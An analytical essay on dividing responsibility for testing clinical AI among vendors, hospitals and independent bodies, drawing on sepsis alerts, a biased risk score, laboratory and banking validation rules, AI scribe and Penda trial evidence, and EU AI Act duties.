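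In the focus groups behind *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, some participants wanted developers, health systems and clinicians to share responsibility. Others feared that sharing it would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care. That concern is fair, but a hospital can be accountable to patients for everything while other parties do some of the testing.

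### Five questions about a testing task

Who should do a given test depends partly on who has the information, who can act on the result, who can do the test most cheaply, who has reason to report the result honestly, and who suffers if the model fails.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, pay for that harm. A party that expects to pay will take any precaution that costs less than the harm, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions low.

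Which party can do the work most easily depends on the task. Suppose a hospital's laboratory reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre, but the model was built for millimoles per litre. The numbers would be nine times too high, and the model would score a healthy patient as critically ill. Someone who knows the laboratory could spot this in an hour, while the vendor would have to inspect every customer's data feed. The vendor can more easily fix a misleading input such as antibiotic orders, because it can remove the input once for all customers.

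| | Vendor | Hospital | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Inputs, training records, planned updates | Patients, outcomes, staff response | Only what others supply, but from many sites |
| Power to act | Can redesign or withdraw the model | Can change the threshold or switch the model off | Can publish results or refuse approval |
| Cost | One test serves many buyers | Cheap for local facts, expensive for accuracy | One test serves many buyers, but data access costs money |
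| Reason to be honest | Weak, because it sells the product | Mixed, because it has paid for the product and fears lawsuits | Depends on who pays it |
| Harm if the model fails | Lost sales and capped liability | Lawsuits, and injury to people in its care | Mostly reputation |

Patients bear most of the harm but do none of the testing, so the party that can test the model at the lowest cost cannot be left to do so unsupervised.

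The doctor or nurse who receives the alert is a poor candidate for the duty, although the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Its example is a thyroid ultrasound in which the doctor sees a harmless cyst but the AI flags a probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it takes time and exposes the doctor to blame if the AI was right.

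W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), citing a growing body of research showing that clinicians are badly prepared for this role. Another reason is that a nurse can notice false alerts but not the patients the model missed.

### The case for testing by the vendor

The economic argument for the vendor is that one test can serve every buyer. An average audit at Stanford took 115 hours, but about 40 of those went into work that needs doing only once, so a repeat would take about 75. If each of the 95 organisations running version 2 of Epic's model in August 2025 did its own audit from scratch, the total would be about 10,900 hours. If Epic did the 40 hours of shared work and the customers did the rest, it would be about 7,200.

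That saves a third of the work but leaves the rest to the customers. The estimate also favors the vendor, because the 75 hours are based on a team that has done the audit before.

It is also arguably fairer for the vendor to carry the duty, because it earns money from every hospital that runs the model and can recover the cost of testing through the price. If Epic spent $1 million on tests at many sites and spread the cost over the 731 hospitals with version 2, each would pay about $1,400. A hospital with 25 beds could not buy a useful test of its own for that amount.

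Physicians' groups have some sympathy for this position. A resolution put to the AMA in 2026 quotes a call for standards that developers would have to meet after release, "to ensure ongoing integrity of tools". European law already assigns most of the testing to the vendor.

Even an honest vendor cannot tell from its own training records how its model will perform at a particular hospital. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, and Epic could not have calculated either number from those records. Vendors also sometimes choose the wrong target, as Epic did when it first relied on billing codes to define sepsis.

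### The case for testing by the hospital

Only the hospital can see the patients, their outcomes and what staff do when an alert appears. Price (2022) builds on this in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, arguing that central review, such as the FDA's, struggles to guarantee good performance in very different settings, especially poorly resourced ones. Price therefore proposes "distributed governance", in which evaluation and oversight happen where the system runs. Policymakers would simplify the task and help hospitals build the skills for it.

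The proposal depends on that help. If a rule required every hospital to validate its models but provided no money or shared tools, the hospitals that complied would mostly be those that already validate, because independent hospitals, which test far less than members of hospital systems, would still lack the means. American policy has so far left validation to hospitals without giving them much of the support Price describes, and the repeal of the model card removed some of that support.

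Hospitals also have leverage because they choose what to buy, though small hospitals have less of it. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor have the most direct influence over whether those tools narrow or widen racial disparities. The paper includes a checklist to use before purchase, model contract clauses, and a lighter version of the process for small hospitals and those that treat many poor patients.

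Liability law could give both vendors and hospitals a reason to do their part. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries anywhere in their system, instead of asking which doctor was at fault. This would apply only if the hospital has the information it needs to adapt and monitor the model. If a developer keeps that information secret, they argue, the liability should move to the developer.

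This is probably the best single rule available, because it gives the patient one party to sue, the hospital a reason to test, and the vendor a reason to hand over its list of inputs and its log of scores. But the rule needs protection from contracts, since a liability cap or a hold-harmless clause could put the loss back on the hospital. It also does little for a hospital that has all the information but nobody to analyse it.

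A British commission has proposed something similar. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and health providers to set out what each side will do to control risk. It warns that front-line staff could otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

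### The case for an independent body

An independent body is more likely than the vendor or the hospital to look for poor results and publish them. The vendor wants to sell the model. The hospital has already paid for it and trained its staff on it, and may not want a bad result on file if a patient sues.

An independent body can also make results comparable. The Digital Medicine Society's *Healthcare is building an AI economy without an accountability layer* argues that expectations for evidence vary widely between buyers, and that health systems have no consistent way to evaluate the tools they adopt. The studies of version 2, for example, used different time windows to evaluate individual scores, so a buyer cannot directly compare their results.

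But an assurance laboratory, like any outsider, does not see what happens on the wards, and its independence depends on how it is funded. It may also lack the power to make anyone act on its findings. Harris Health, for example, switched on version 1 well after Michigan had published its results.

Independent testing needs the backing of a body with authority. One version is the British commission's staged route to market, in which a new product would go first to health providers that can show they are ready for AI. These providers would apply extra controls and gather evidence before the product received full authorisation. Well-equipped hospitals would then do the expensive early testing for the others, although their results would apply less well to small hospitals.

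### Hospitals that build their own

If a hospital builds its own model, it is both developer and deployer, so the people who choose the inputs can ask their colleagues how nurses order lactate tests.

*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) sets out a method for hospitals called EURAID (European Responsible AI Development). A mostly German group of clinicians, engineers, lawyers, officials and trade unionists developed it, partly through four workshops of 5 to 25 people in 2024 and 2025. Members of the group then spent four months agreeing on the text. A hospital that follows EURAID first brings together everyone with a stake in the tool, including managers, clinicians, data scientists, quality staff, regulatory specialists and employee representatives, to agree on its purpose.

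The group argues that developers often design and test systems far from the wards, so the tools fit badly and staff resist them or work around them. This agrees with much of the evidence on sepsis alerts. However, the workshops produced agreement among stakeholders, not measurements of accuracy or patient outcomes. The group also chose an in-house tool as its example because it shows more of the collaborative process, which is not an argument that hospitals should stop buying tools.

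Building a model in-house costs far more than testing a vendor's, and most small hospitals cannot do it. European device law also lets a hospital make a device for its own use only if no equivalent product on the market adequately meets its patients' needs, and the hospital may not transfer the device to another organisation.

Hospitals that build their own models also have a conflict of interest, because a physician who has spent two years building a model has as much reason as any vendor to judge it favorably. According to the 2023 survey, American hospitals that build their own models test more often than others, but often nobody outside the hospital checks the results. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated. An in-house model therefore needs reviewers who did not build it.

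### A biased score that three parties had to find and fix

The 2019 *Science* study that California cited shows what each party can contribute. It examined a commercial score used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that level, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

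The model was biased because its maker had trained it to predict healthcare costs, which understated how ill Black patients were. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that ran an ordinary local validation, comparing predicted costs with actual costs, would have approved it.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams tried a new target that combined costs with measures of health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

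If the duty belongs to whoever can find a problem at the lowest cost, the maker should have found this one first. It had the data and could have done the analysis in-house, and only the maker could correct the score for every customer. It seems to have lacked a reason to look. The hospital had records that could reveal the problem, and the outside researchers asked a question that a routine check would have left out. They could investigate it only because they had the scores, the inputs and the outcomes together, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. The maker also cooperated voluntarily, and a single case does not show how often other makers would.

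### How clinical laboratories divide the work

American laboratories have worked under a division of this kind for more than 20 years. Federal rules require a laboratory to check a new test system, such as a blood analyser, before using it to report any patient's result. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2015) set out two levels of duty in section 493.1253 of title 42 of the federal regulations. The provision was still in place in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's online copy, *Establishment and verification of performance specifications*.

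| | Unmodified system that the FDA has cleared or approved | System that the laboratory modified or built, that needs no FDA clearance, or that has no figures from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Verify the maker's figures | Establish the figures from scratch |
| What to measure | Accuracy, precision, and the range of values the system can report | The same, plus the smallest amount it can detect, interference from other substances, and anything else the test requires |
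| Normal values | Check that the maker's range suits the laboratory's own patients | Work out the range |

The lighter duty takes little work. Laboratories commonly check the maker's normal range on samples from 20 healthy local people, and accept it if no more than two results fall outside. If the range covers 95% of healthy people, it passes about 92% of the time. If it covers only 80%, it still passes about 21% of the time, so the check catches large errors but misses some smaller ones.

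For many common tests, CMS also requires an outside check. An approved programme sends the laboratory samples several times a year, and the laboratory has to report its results without knowing the right answers.

If this rule applied to sepsis alerts, only an unmodified, FDA-cleared product, such as Bayesian Health's alert, would qualify for the lighter duty. A hospital would have to establish performance from scratch if it modified Epic's model by retraining it on its own records, or if its vendor supplied no figures. The rule gives vendors a reason to publish good evidence, because their customers then have less to do. That incentive is worth copying, but the rule's exemption for systems that laboratories were already using before 24 April 2003 is not. A similar exemption for AI would have excused every hospital already running version 1 from checking it.

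The analogy fails in three places:

- A laboratory can buy a sample with a known potassium level, but a hospital cannot order a patient whose sepsis status is known in advance. It has to wait for real cases, which may take a small hospital years.
- An analyser that reports a potassium level does not change the potassium in the tube. A sepsis alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, which distorts any test after launch.
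- The laboratory rule covers whether a measurement is right, not whether acting on it helps anyone. A perfectly verified lactate test can still lead to needless treatment.

Laboratories also have a director who must approve and sign each procedure before staff use it. American hospitals have no equivalent officer for predictive models, and creating that position might be the cheapest part of the laboratory system to copy.

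### How banks check the models they buy

Banks also buy models, for instance to estimate which borrowers will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on checking them, often called SR 11-7. The OCC (2011) wanted vendors to explain how they built a product, show suitable test results, state its limits, keep monitoring it, and tell clients what they found. The bank then had to validate its own use of the product, including any customisation, and compare the product's predictions with its own outcomes.

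Several of the details would transfer well to hospitals:

- If the vendor hides the code, the bank can change one input at a time and watch the output. A hospital could do this with invented patients, for example by deleting the lactate result, provided that the vendor supplies a test version of the software.
- The bank can run another model alongside as a benchmark. NEWS, whose formula is public, would serve for sepsis.
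- If the bank has too little data to validate a model before use, it should record that fact, tell the people who rely on the model, and add other controls. A hospital with 30 sepsis cases could tell its nurses that nobody has yet shown how many cases the alert misses there.
- If staff often override the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revising.
- The bank should plan for the day when the vendor stops supporting the product.

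On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter version. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still treats the validation of vendor models as important, and now says either internal or outside parties may do it. It no longer lists what vendors should supply, and it notes that banks might not receive the code, data or methods behind a product. It does not cover generative AI.

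The duty is also weaker. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that announced the change, says the guidance is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The 2011 version was never law either, but it got much of its force from examiners using it when they inspected banks.

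The analogy with banking is weak partly because hospitals have never had such examiners for predictive models, and the 2026 revision makes banking a less useful example of enforcement than it was. Banks also have a more direct interest in an honest test, because a bank loses its own money when a model underestimates defaults, while most of the loss from a failed sepsis alert falls on the patient. (Banks have the same problem with applicants whom a model wrongly refuses, since the applicant bears that loss and the bank may never learn of the mistake.) Finally, banks record defaults in their own accounts, while a hospital has to decide what counts as sepsis before it can count cases.

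The size limit would be the least suitable part to apply to hospitals. A bad model at a small bank mostly threatens that bank, so regulators can reasonably let it do less validation. A patient in a small hospital needs a working alert as much as one in a large hospital, but small hospitals are the least likely to have tested theirs. Hospitals below a certain size need someone else to do part of the validation rather than an exemption from it.

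### A division for single-purpose models

For a model with one job, such as a sepsis alert, the table below assigns each task to the party that does best on the five questions. The last column matters as much as the middle one. For example, if a vendor will not supply the log of scores, the hospital cannot do its silent run, and by Price and Cohen's reasoning the vendor should be responsible for the consequences.

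| Task | Best placed party | What the others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what the model predicts, and how to define a case | Vendor | Hospitals: the decision the alert should change. Outside researchers: a check that the target reflects patients' health |
| Remove inputs that reveal what doctors already suspect | Vendor | Hospitals: how and when their staff order tests |
| Test the original version at many sites, including on scores from before treatment | Independent body, with all buyers sharing the cost | Vendor: the model and its documents. Hospitals: records from small sites as well as large ones |
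| Publish expected results by type of ward and by how common the condition is | Vendor | Hospitals: their local results, good or bad |
| Match inputs to local codes and units | Hospital | Vendor: a full input list and a test version that accepts invented patients |
| Run the model silently and count the alerts | Hospital | Vendor: a log of every score with its time |
| Estimate accuracy where cases are few | Group of similar hospitals, or a regional hub | Each hospital: its counts, using one agreed definition. Vendor: which version each site runs |
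| Set the threshold and decide who responds | Hospital | Vendor: results at several thresholds |
| Look for bias between groups of patients | Hospital for its own patients, outside researchers for groups too small to judge at one site | Vendor: the training target, the inputs and a repeat of the analysis on national data |
| Test a retrained model | Hospital, using reviewers who did not retrain it | Vendor: the original version, to run alongside |
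| Find out whether patients do better | Outside researchers working with several hospitals | Hospitals: a trial that shows alerts for some patients only. Vendor: software that can do this |
| Watch for drift at one site | Hospital | Vendor: notice of every change to the model |
| Warn all customers of a fault | Vendor | Hospitals: prompt reports of failures |
| Switch the model off | Hospital | Vendor: a way to return to the previous version |

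## What must a site still test when the model is general-purpose?

A site still has to test the whole AI system as its own staff will use it, including the model, its instructions, data sources, tools and interface. People can put a general-purpose model to many uses its developer never specified, so the developer cannot know what instructions, records and working habits it will be used with. The main example is the large language model, which produces text in reply to text. Hospitals use these models to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise charts and answer questions about patients.

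A site can check a sepsis alert's score against records that later show whether the patient had sepsis, but a drafted note has no such outcome. Software that listens to a consultation and writes the note can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Omissions are the hardest to catch because a note with a missing allergy looks complete, so the reviewer needs the recording.

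The reviewer also needs the AI's draft of the note. In a pilot at the University of Chicago Medical Center, clinicians could edit the draft before moving it into the patient's record (*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*). A hospital that keeps only the edited version cannot tell what the system wrote. Together, the recording, the draft and the final note serve the same purpose as the log of scores for a sepsis alert.

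Even with all three, reviewers will disagree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), two physicians independently rated the records of 1,387 clinic visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Four layers

That study tested AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if the clinician may want to look at something, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The tool has four layers, and different people can test each one.

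| Layer | At Penda | Who can best test it | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o, from OpenAI | The developer | General medical knowledge, speed, results on standard tests |
| Product | AI Consult, which Penda built with its record-software supplier | Whoever built the product | Whether the software consults the model at the right moment and shows the answer properly |
| Site configuration | Instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves a red alert | The site | Whether the answers suit local patients, tests and routines |
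| People | The clinicians who see the alerts | The site | Whether they read the alerts, act on them and change their habits |

Penda found faults in every layer except the first. An early version consulted the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next, causing a loop of pop-ups. Penda caught these product faults by testing before launch.

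Other faults came from the configuration. The model's standard called for fuller patient histories than Penda's clinicians normally take. This was medically reasonable but produced too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed the standard. No developer could have set it for Penda, because it depends on how much Penda's clinicians can realistically write down.

Two problems appeared in live use that a test on old records would have missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers came back too slowly to be useful, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits late, after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

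In many hospitals, different companies supply the layers. One firm may supply the model, while a downstream provider builds the note-taking tool on it and a third firm supplies the record software the tool runs in. Staff at Singapore General Hospital built their own note-taking tool on GPT-4o (*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*), so the hospital has to do the builder's tests as well as its own.

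Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, similarly separate the model, the system and society. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure this on recordings, but the harm depends on how people use the transcript, such as whether a court makes it part of the official record. They add that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in a model's later uses. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a good result in the first layer will carry through to the fourth.

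### One model, two scores

The same base model can get very different results in different systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to it and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games, all solvable by people, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

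The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier version of the model at several levels of reasoning effort.

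| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result in each set-up | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the set-up, but its figures for the other models match their scores in the adapted harness. The set-up also changes which model scores best, as Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two in the adapted one.

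OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings preserve reasoning and condense long conversations. With both enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize reports scores from both a standard harness, to compare models under identical conditions, and an adapted one, to show what a model can do with the features its own developer designed. A hospital needs to know how the model performs in the set-up it has bought, which neither score measures.

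A hospital should probably expect a gap smaller than 30 points from a note-taking tool. The games can run to hundreds of moves, so they depend heavily on memory, whereas a tool that drafts a note can work from one transcript. The games are a closer comparison for a tool that answers questions about a patient with ten years of records. If the product condenses those records to make them fit, a penicillin allergy from year two may be lost before the model reads them. A hospital can test for this by putting such facts in invented charts of different lengths and asking the tool about them.

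### What a trial in Nairobi could and could not show

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the system ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits from late January to mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which had involved the tool.

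In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool averted one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found one in about 49% of visits with it.

A green tick was also weak reassurance. Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the system's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours help separate better visits from worse ones, but a clinician can't assume that green means the treatment is correct.

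The first month gave smaller gains on three of the four measures.

| Reduction in errors | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The margins of error overlap, so some of the change could be chance, but Penda had a good explanation for it. At first, clinicians left the problems behind red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then fixed the slowness, sent in colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching would probably get results closer to those in the first column.

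The study could not show whether the tool made patients better. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Raters judged the written record, so a clinician could have scored higher because the tool prompted them to write more. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinding limit how much that could have distorted the result, but an independent replication would still be useful.

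### Note-taking tools

Most evaluations of AI note-taking tools measure doctors' time and tiredness. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review, describes two randomised trials from 2025. Lukac and others assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or a control group for 12 weeks. Task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla on a 400-point scale, and documentation time fell by 9.5% with Nabla. Afshar and others followed 66 clinicians using a third product, Abridge, for 24 weeks and found less exhaustion. Both designs are sound for measuring these outcomes, but neither main result would have changed if one note in 200 had contained an invented symptom that nobody noticed.

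Stanford's emergency department evaluated an ambient AI scribe using its own records from 10,336 encounters. Physicians spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation per encounter when they used the scribe, after adjustment for patients and setting (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*). That is about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 encounters. But physicians chose when to use the scribe, and the adjustment may not capture all their reasons. The figure also covers only time during the shift and doesn't measure whether the notes were right.

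The time these tools save varies by site, as the accuracy of the sepsis alert did. Across five US academic institutions, clinicians who adopted them saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. At Kaiser Permanente, where more than 7,000 physicians had the tool, the estimated saving was about a minute per visit (*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies, which found that documentation workload fell moderately, but that results varied widely and the studies' methods were generally weak.

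There is less evidence on the notes themselves. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study comparing Abridge with human scribes over 710 emergency encounters. Abridge's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children, and physicians typed more when they used it. An emergency department that sees few children could miss this problem if it looked only at average quality. The same review mentions a study in which AI notes were shorter, which might mean they were more efficient or left things out.

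A site test also covers only what happens during the test. Singapore General Hospital evaluated a tool that transcribes five languages, but over five months it observed consultations in English, Mandarin and Malay, and none in Tamil or Cantonese. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists differing accents among the open questions about these tools. A hospital with many patients who speak a less common language or dialect should therefore arrange to record some consultations in it.

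### What 300 clean outputs can rule out

Serious faults may be rare, and a review of a few hundred outputs can easily miss them. Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of outputs. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest p that a clean sample leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 outputs:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

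If a site finds no faults in a sample, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, a hospital that drafts 1,000 notes a day and finds no fault in 300 could still have up to ten faulty notes a day. A sample of 300 would miss a fault that occurs in one output out of 200 about 22% of the time.

Penda audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, and reviewers found nothing unsafe in the 99 they could assess. The true rate of unsafe outputs could still have been as high as about 3%, or 12,000 a year over Penda's 400,000 visits. In the later trial, staff reported no harm from the tool's advice in 20,589 visits, which would rule out harm rates above about 0.015% if they noticed and reported every case. If they reported one in ten, the limit rises to about 0.15%.

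The same correction applies to any review. If reviewers spot only half the faults, finding none in 300 outputs is equivalent to finding none in 150, and the upper limit on the fault rate is 2%. The physicians' poor agreement at Penda suggests hospitals should take this seriously.

Checking more outputs quickly becomes time-consuming. At five minutes each, checking 300 outputs takes 25 hours. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year for one person.

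Sites can pool their test results only for faults that they all share. If 1,000 sites each check 300 outputs and find no such fault, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 300,000, or 0.001%.

| Where the fault lies | Clean outputs that count | Rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, in the same version at all 1,000 sites | 300,000 | Above 0.001% |
| A product that 100 of the sites use | 30,000 | Above 0.01% |
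| One site's instructions or data feed | 300 | Above 1% |
| One ward that supplied 30 of that site's outputs | 30 | Above about 10% |

Pooling results across sites is a strong way to test the base model and a fairly strong way to test a popular product, but it adds almost nothing for the two layers that belong to the site. If one hospital's laboratory feed drops the minus sign from a test result, data from 999 hospitals with working feeds won't reveal the fault. Each site therefore has to test those two layers itself, and reading 300 outputs without finding an error still only shows that the error rate is probably below about 1%.

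Random samples are also a poor way to find faults with a known trigger. If one consultation in 1,000 involves an interpreter, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. A hospital can instead stage or collect 300 consultations with interpreters. If none shows a fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate in such consultations is below about 1%. This works only for triggers people have thought of. To catch faults with other triggers, a hospital depends on staff who report odd outputs and on logs that let someone trace them.

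Another language model could do some of the reading. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate visits as the physicians had. On history-taking, each model came within one point of a physician's rating about 87% of the time, while two physicians came that close to each other 78% of the time. But the models' ratings showed treatment errors falling by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. A hospital could reasonably use a model to pick out suspicious notes for people to read, but people should also read a sample of the notes it doesn't flag. The hospital should be more careful about letting a model decide whether the tool works, especially when the same company made both, because they may miss the same errors.

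### When the model changes

A hospital's test can go out of date quickly. *Results*, the ARC Prize list, has entries for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Stanford's audits of its prediction models took eight to ten months. If a hospital took that long to audit a tool that always ran OpenAI's newest model, its report would describe a model several versions old. Pooling reviews from 1,000 sites is also less reliable, because sites that review their outputs at different times may be reviewing different models.

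A newer model may not suit a site better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's judgement, and the same post quotes a benchmark on which the model did much better than its rivals at asking permission before acting. For a hospital, either behaviour could matter more than a higher score on hard problems.

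The site can also change the system. In a small palliative care pilot, resident physicians reviewed each AI-drafted note and then edited the tool's instructions before the next patient (*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*). This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but each set of instructions was tried on only one visit. If every doctor in a hospital can edit the instructions, the hospital could have a different configuration for each doctor.

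The hospital can keep a fixed set of local cases, such as the first 300 reviewed outputs, the staged consultations and the invented charts. It runs them again whenever the model, the instructions or a data source changes, and a person compares the new answers with the old. Each case should run several times, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. If the answers have shifted, a silent run on live patients can follow, as it would for a retrained sepsis alert.

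Penda designed AI Consult to make the base model easy to swap, which makes a silent run of each new model more important. The line between yellow and red responses depends on examples in the instructions, and a different model may apply the same examples more strictly. In the group that never saw the alerts, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red response. If that share jumped to 70% in a silent run of a new model, Penda could adjust the examples before its clinicians got used to dismissing the pop-ups.

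## Who answers for testing general-purpose models in use, and how could the duty be shared?

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the developer of a general-purpose model, the firm that builds a product on it (the downstream provider) and the site that uses the product, while the new US state laws on advanced models deal with catastrophes. Neither requires anyone to check that the model works at a particular site. The downstream provider is probably best placed to do most of the testing. It writes the instructions, usually chooses the version of the model, and can spread the cost over all its customers. It can't do the job alone, because only the developer knows when the model is about to change and only the site sees the patients.

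### What the EU asks of each firm

The AI Act has separate rules for a model and for an AI system built on it. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must document. The developer must give the authorities, on request, documents covering training, testing and evaluation results. It must also give firms that want to build on the model documents that provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. These firms can therefore expect to learn about weak points, but they have no clear right to the underlying test results, and the developer may protect its trade secrets.

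Developers that publish a model and its weights (the numbers set during training) under an open licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a large-scale risk to public health, safety or society. A firm that builds on a small open model may get only what the developer chose to publish.

A downstream provider's duties depend mostly on whether its product counts as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk product, such as a sepsis alert, has to test it and state its accuracy. For other products, the Act requires little testing. A note-writing tool could be in either group. Software that only writes down what people said may not be a medical device, while software that also suggests a diagnosis probably is one. For AI inside a regulated product, the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) adds two lines that are hard to reconcile for such a tool.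 AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience or "service efficiency" is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health is. If the tool left a patient's allergy out of the record, the vendor could cite the first line and the patient could cite the second.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that used a general chat assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first would have changed the assistant's purpose, and would take on the provider's duties, including testing.

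The assistant's original supplier would then have to help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 specifies that this means providing technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. But a supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

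It is unsettled how easily a supplier can use that exit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Commission draft guidelines from May 2026 that treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the supplier excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

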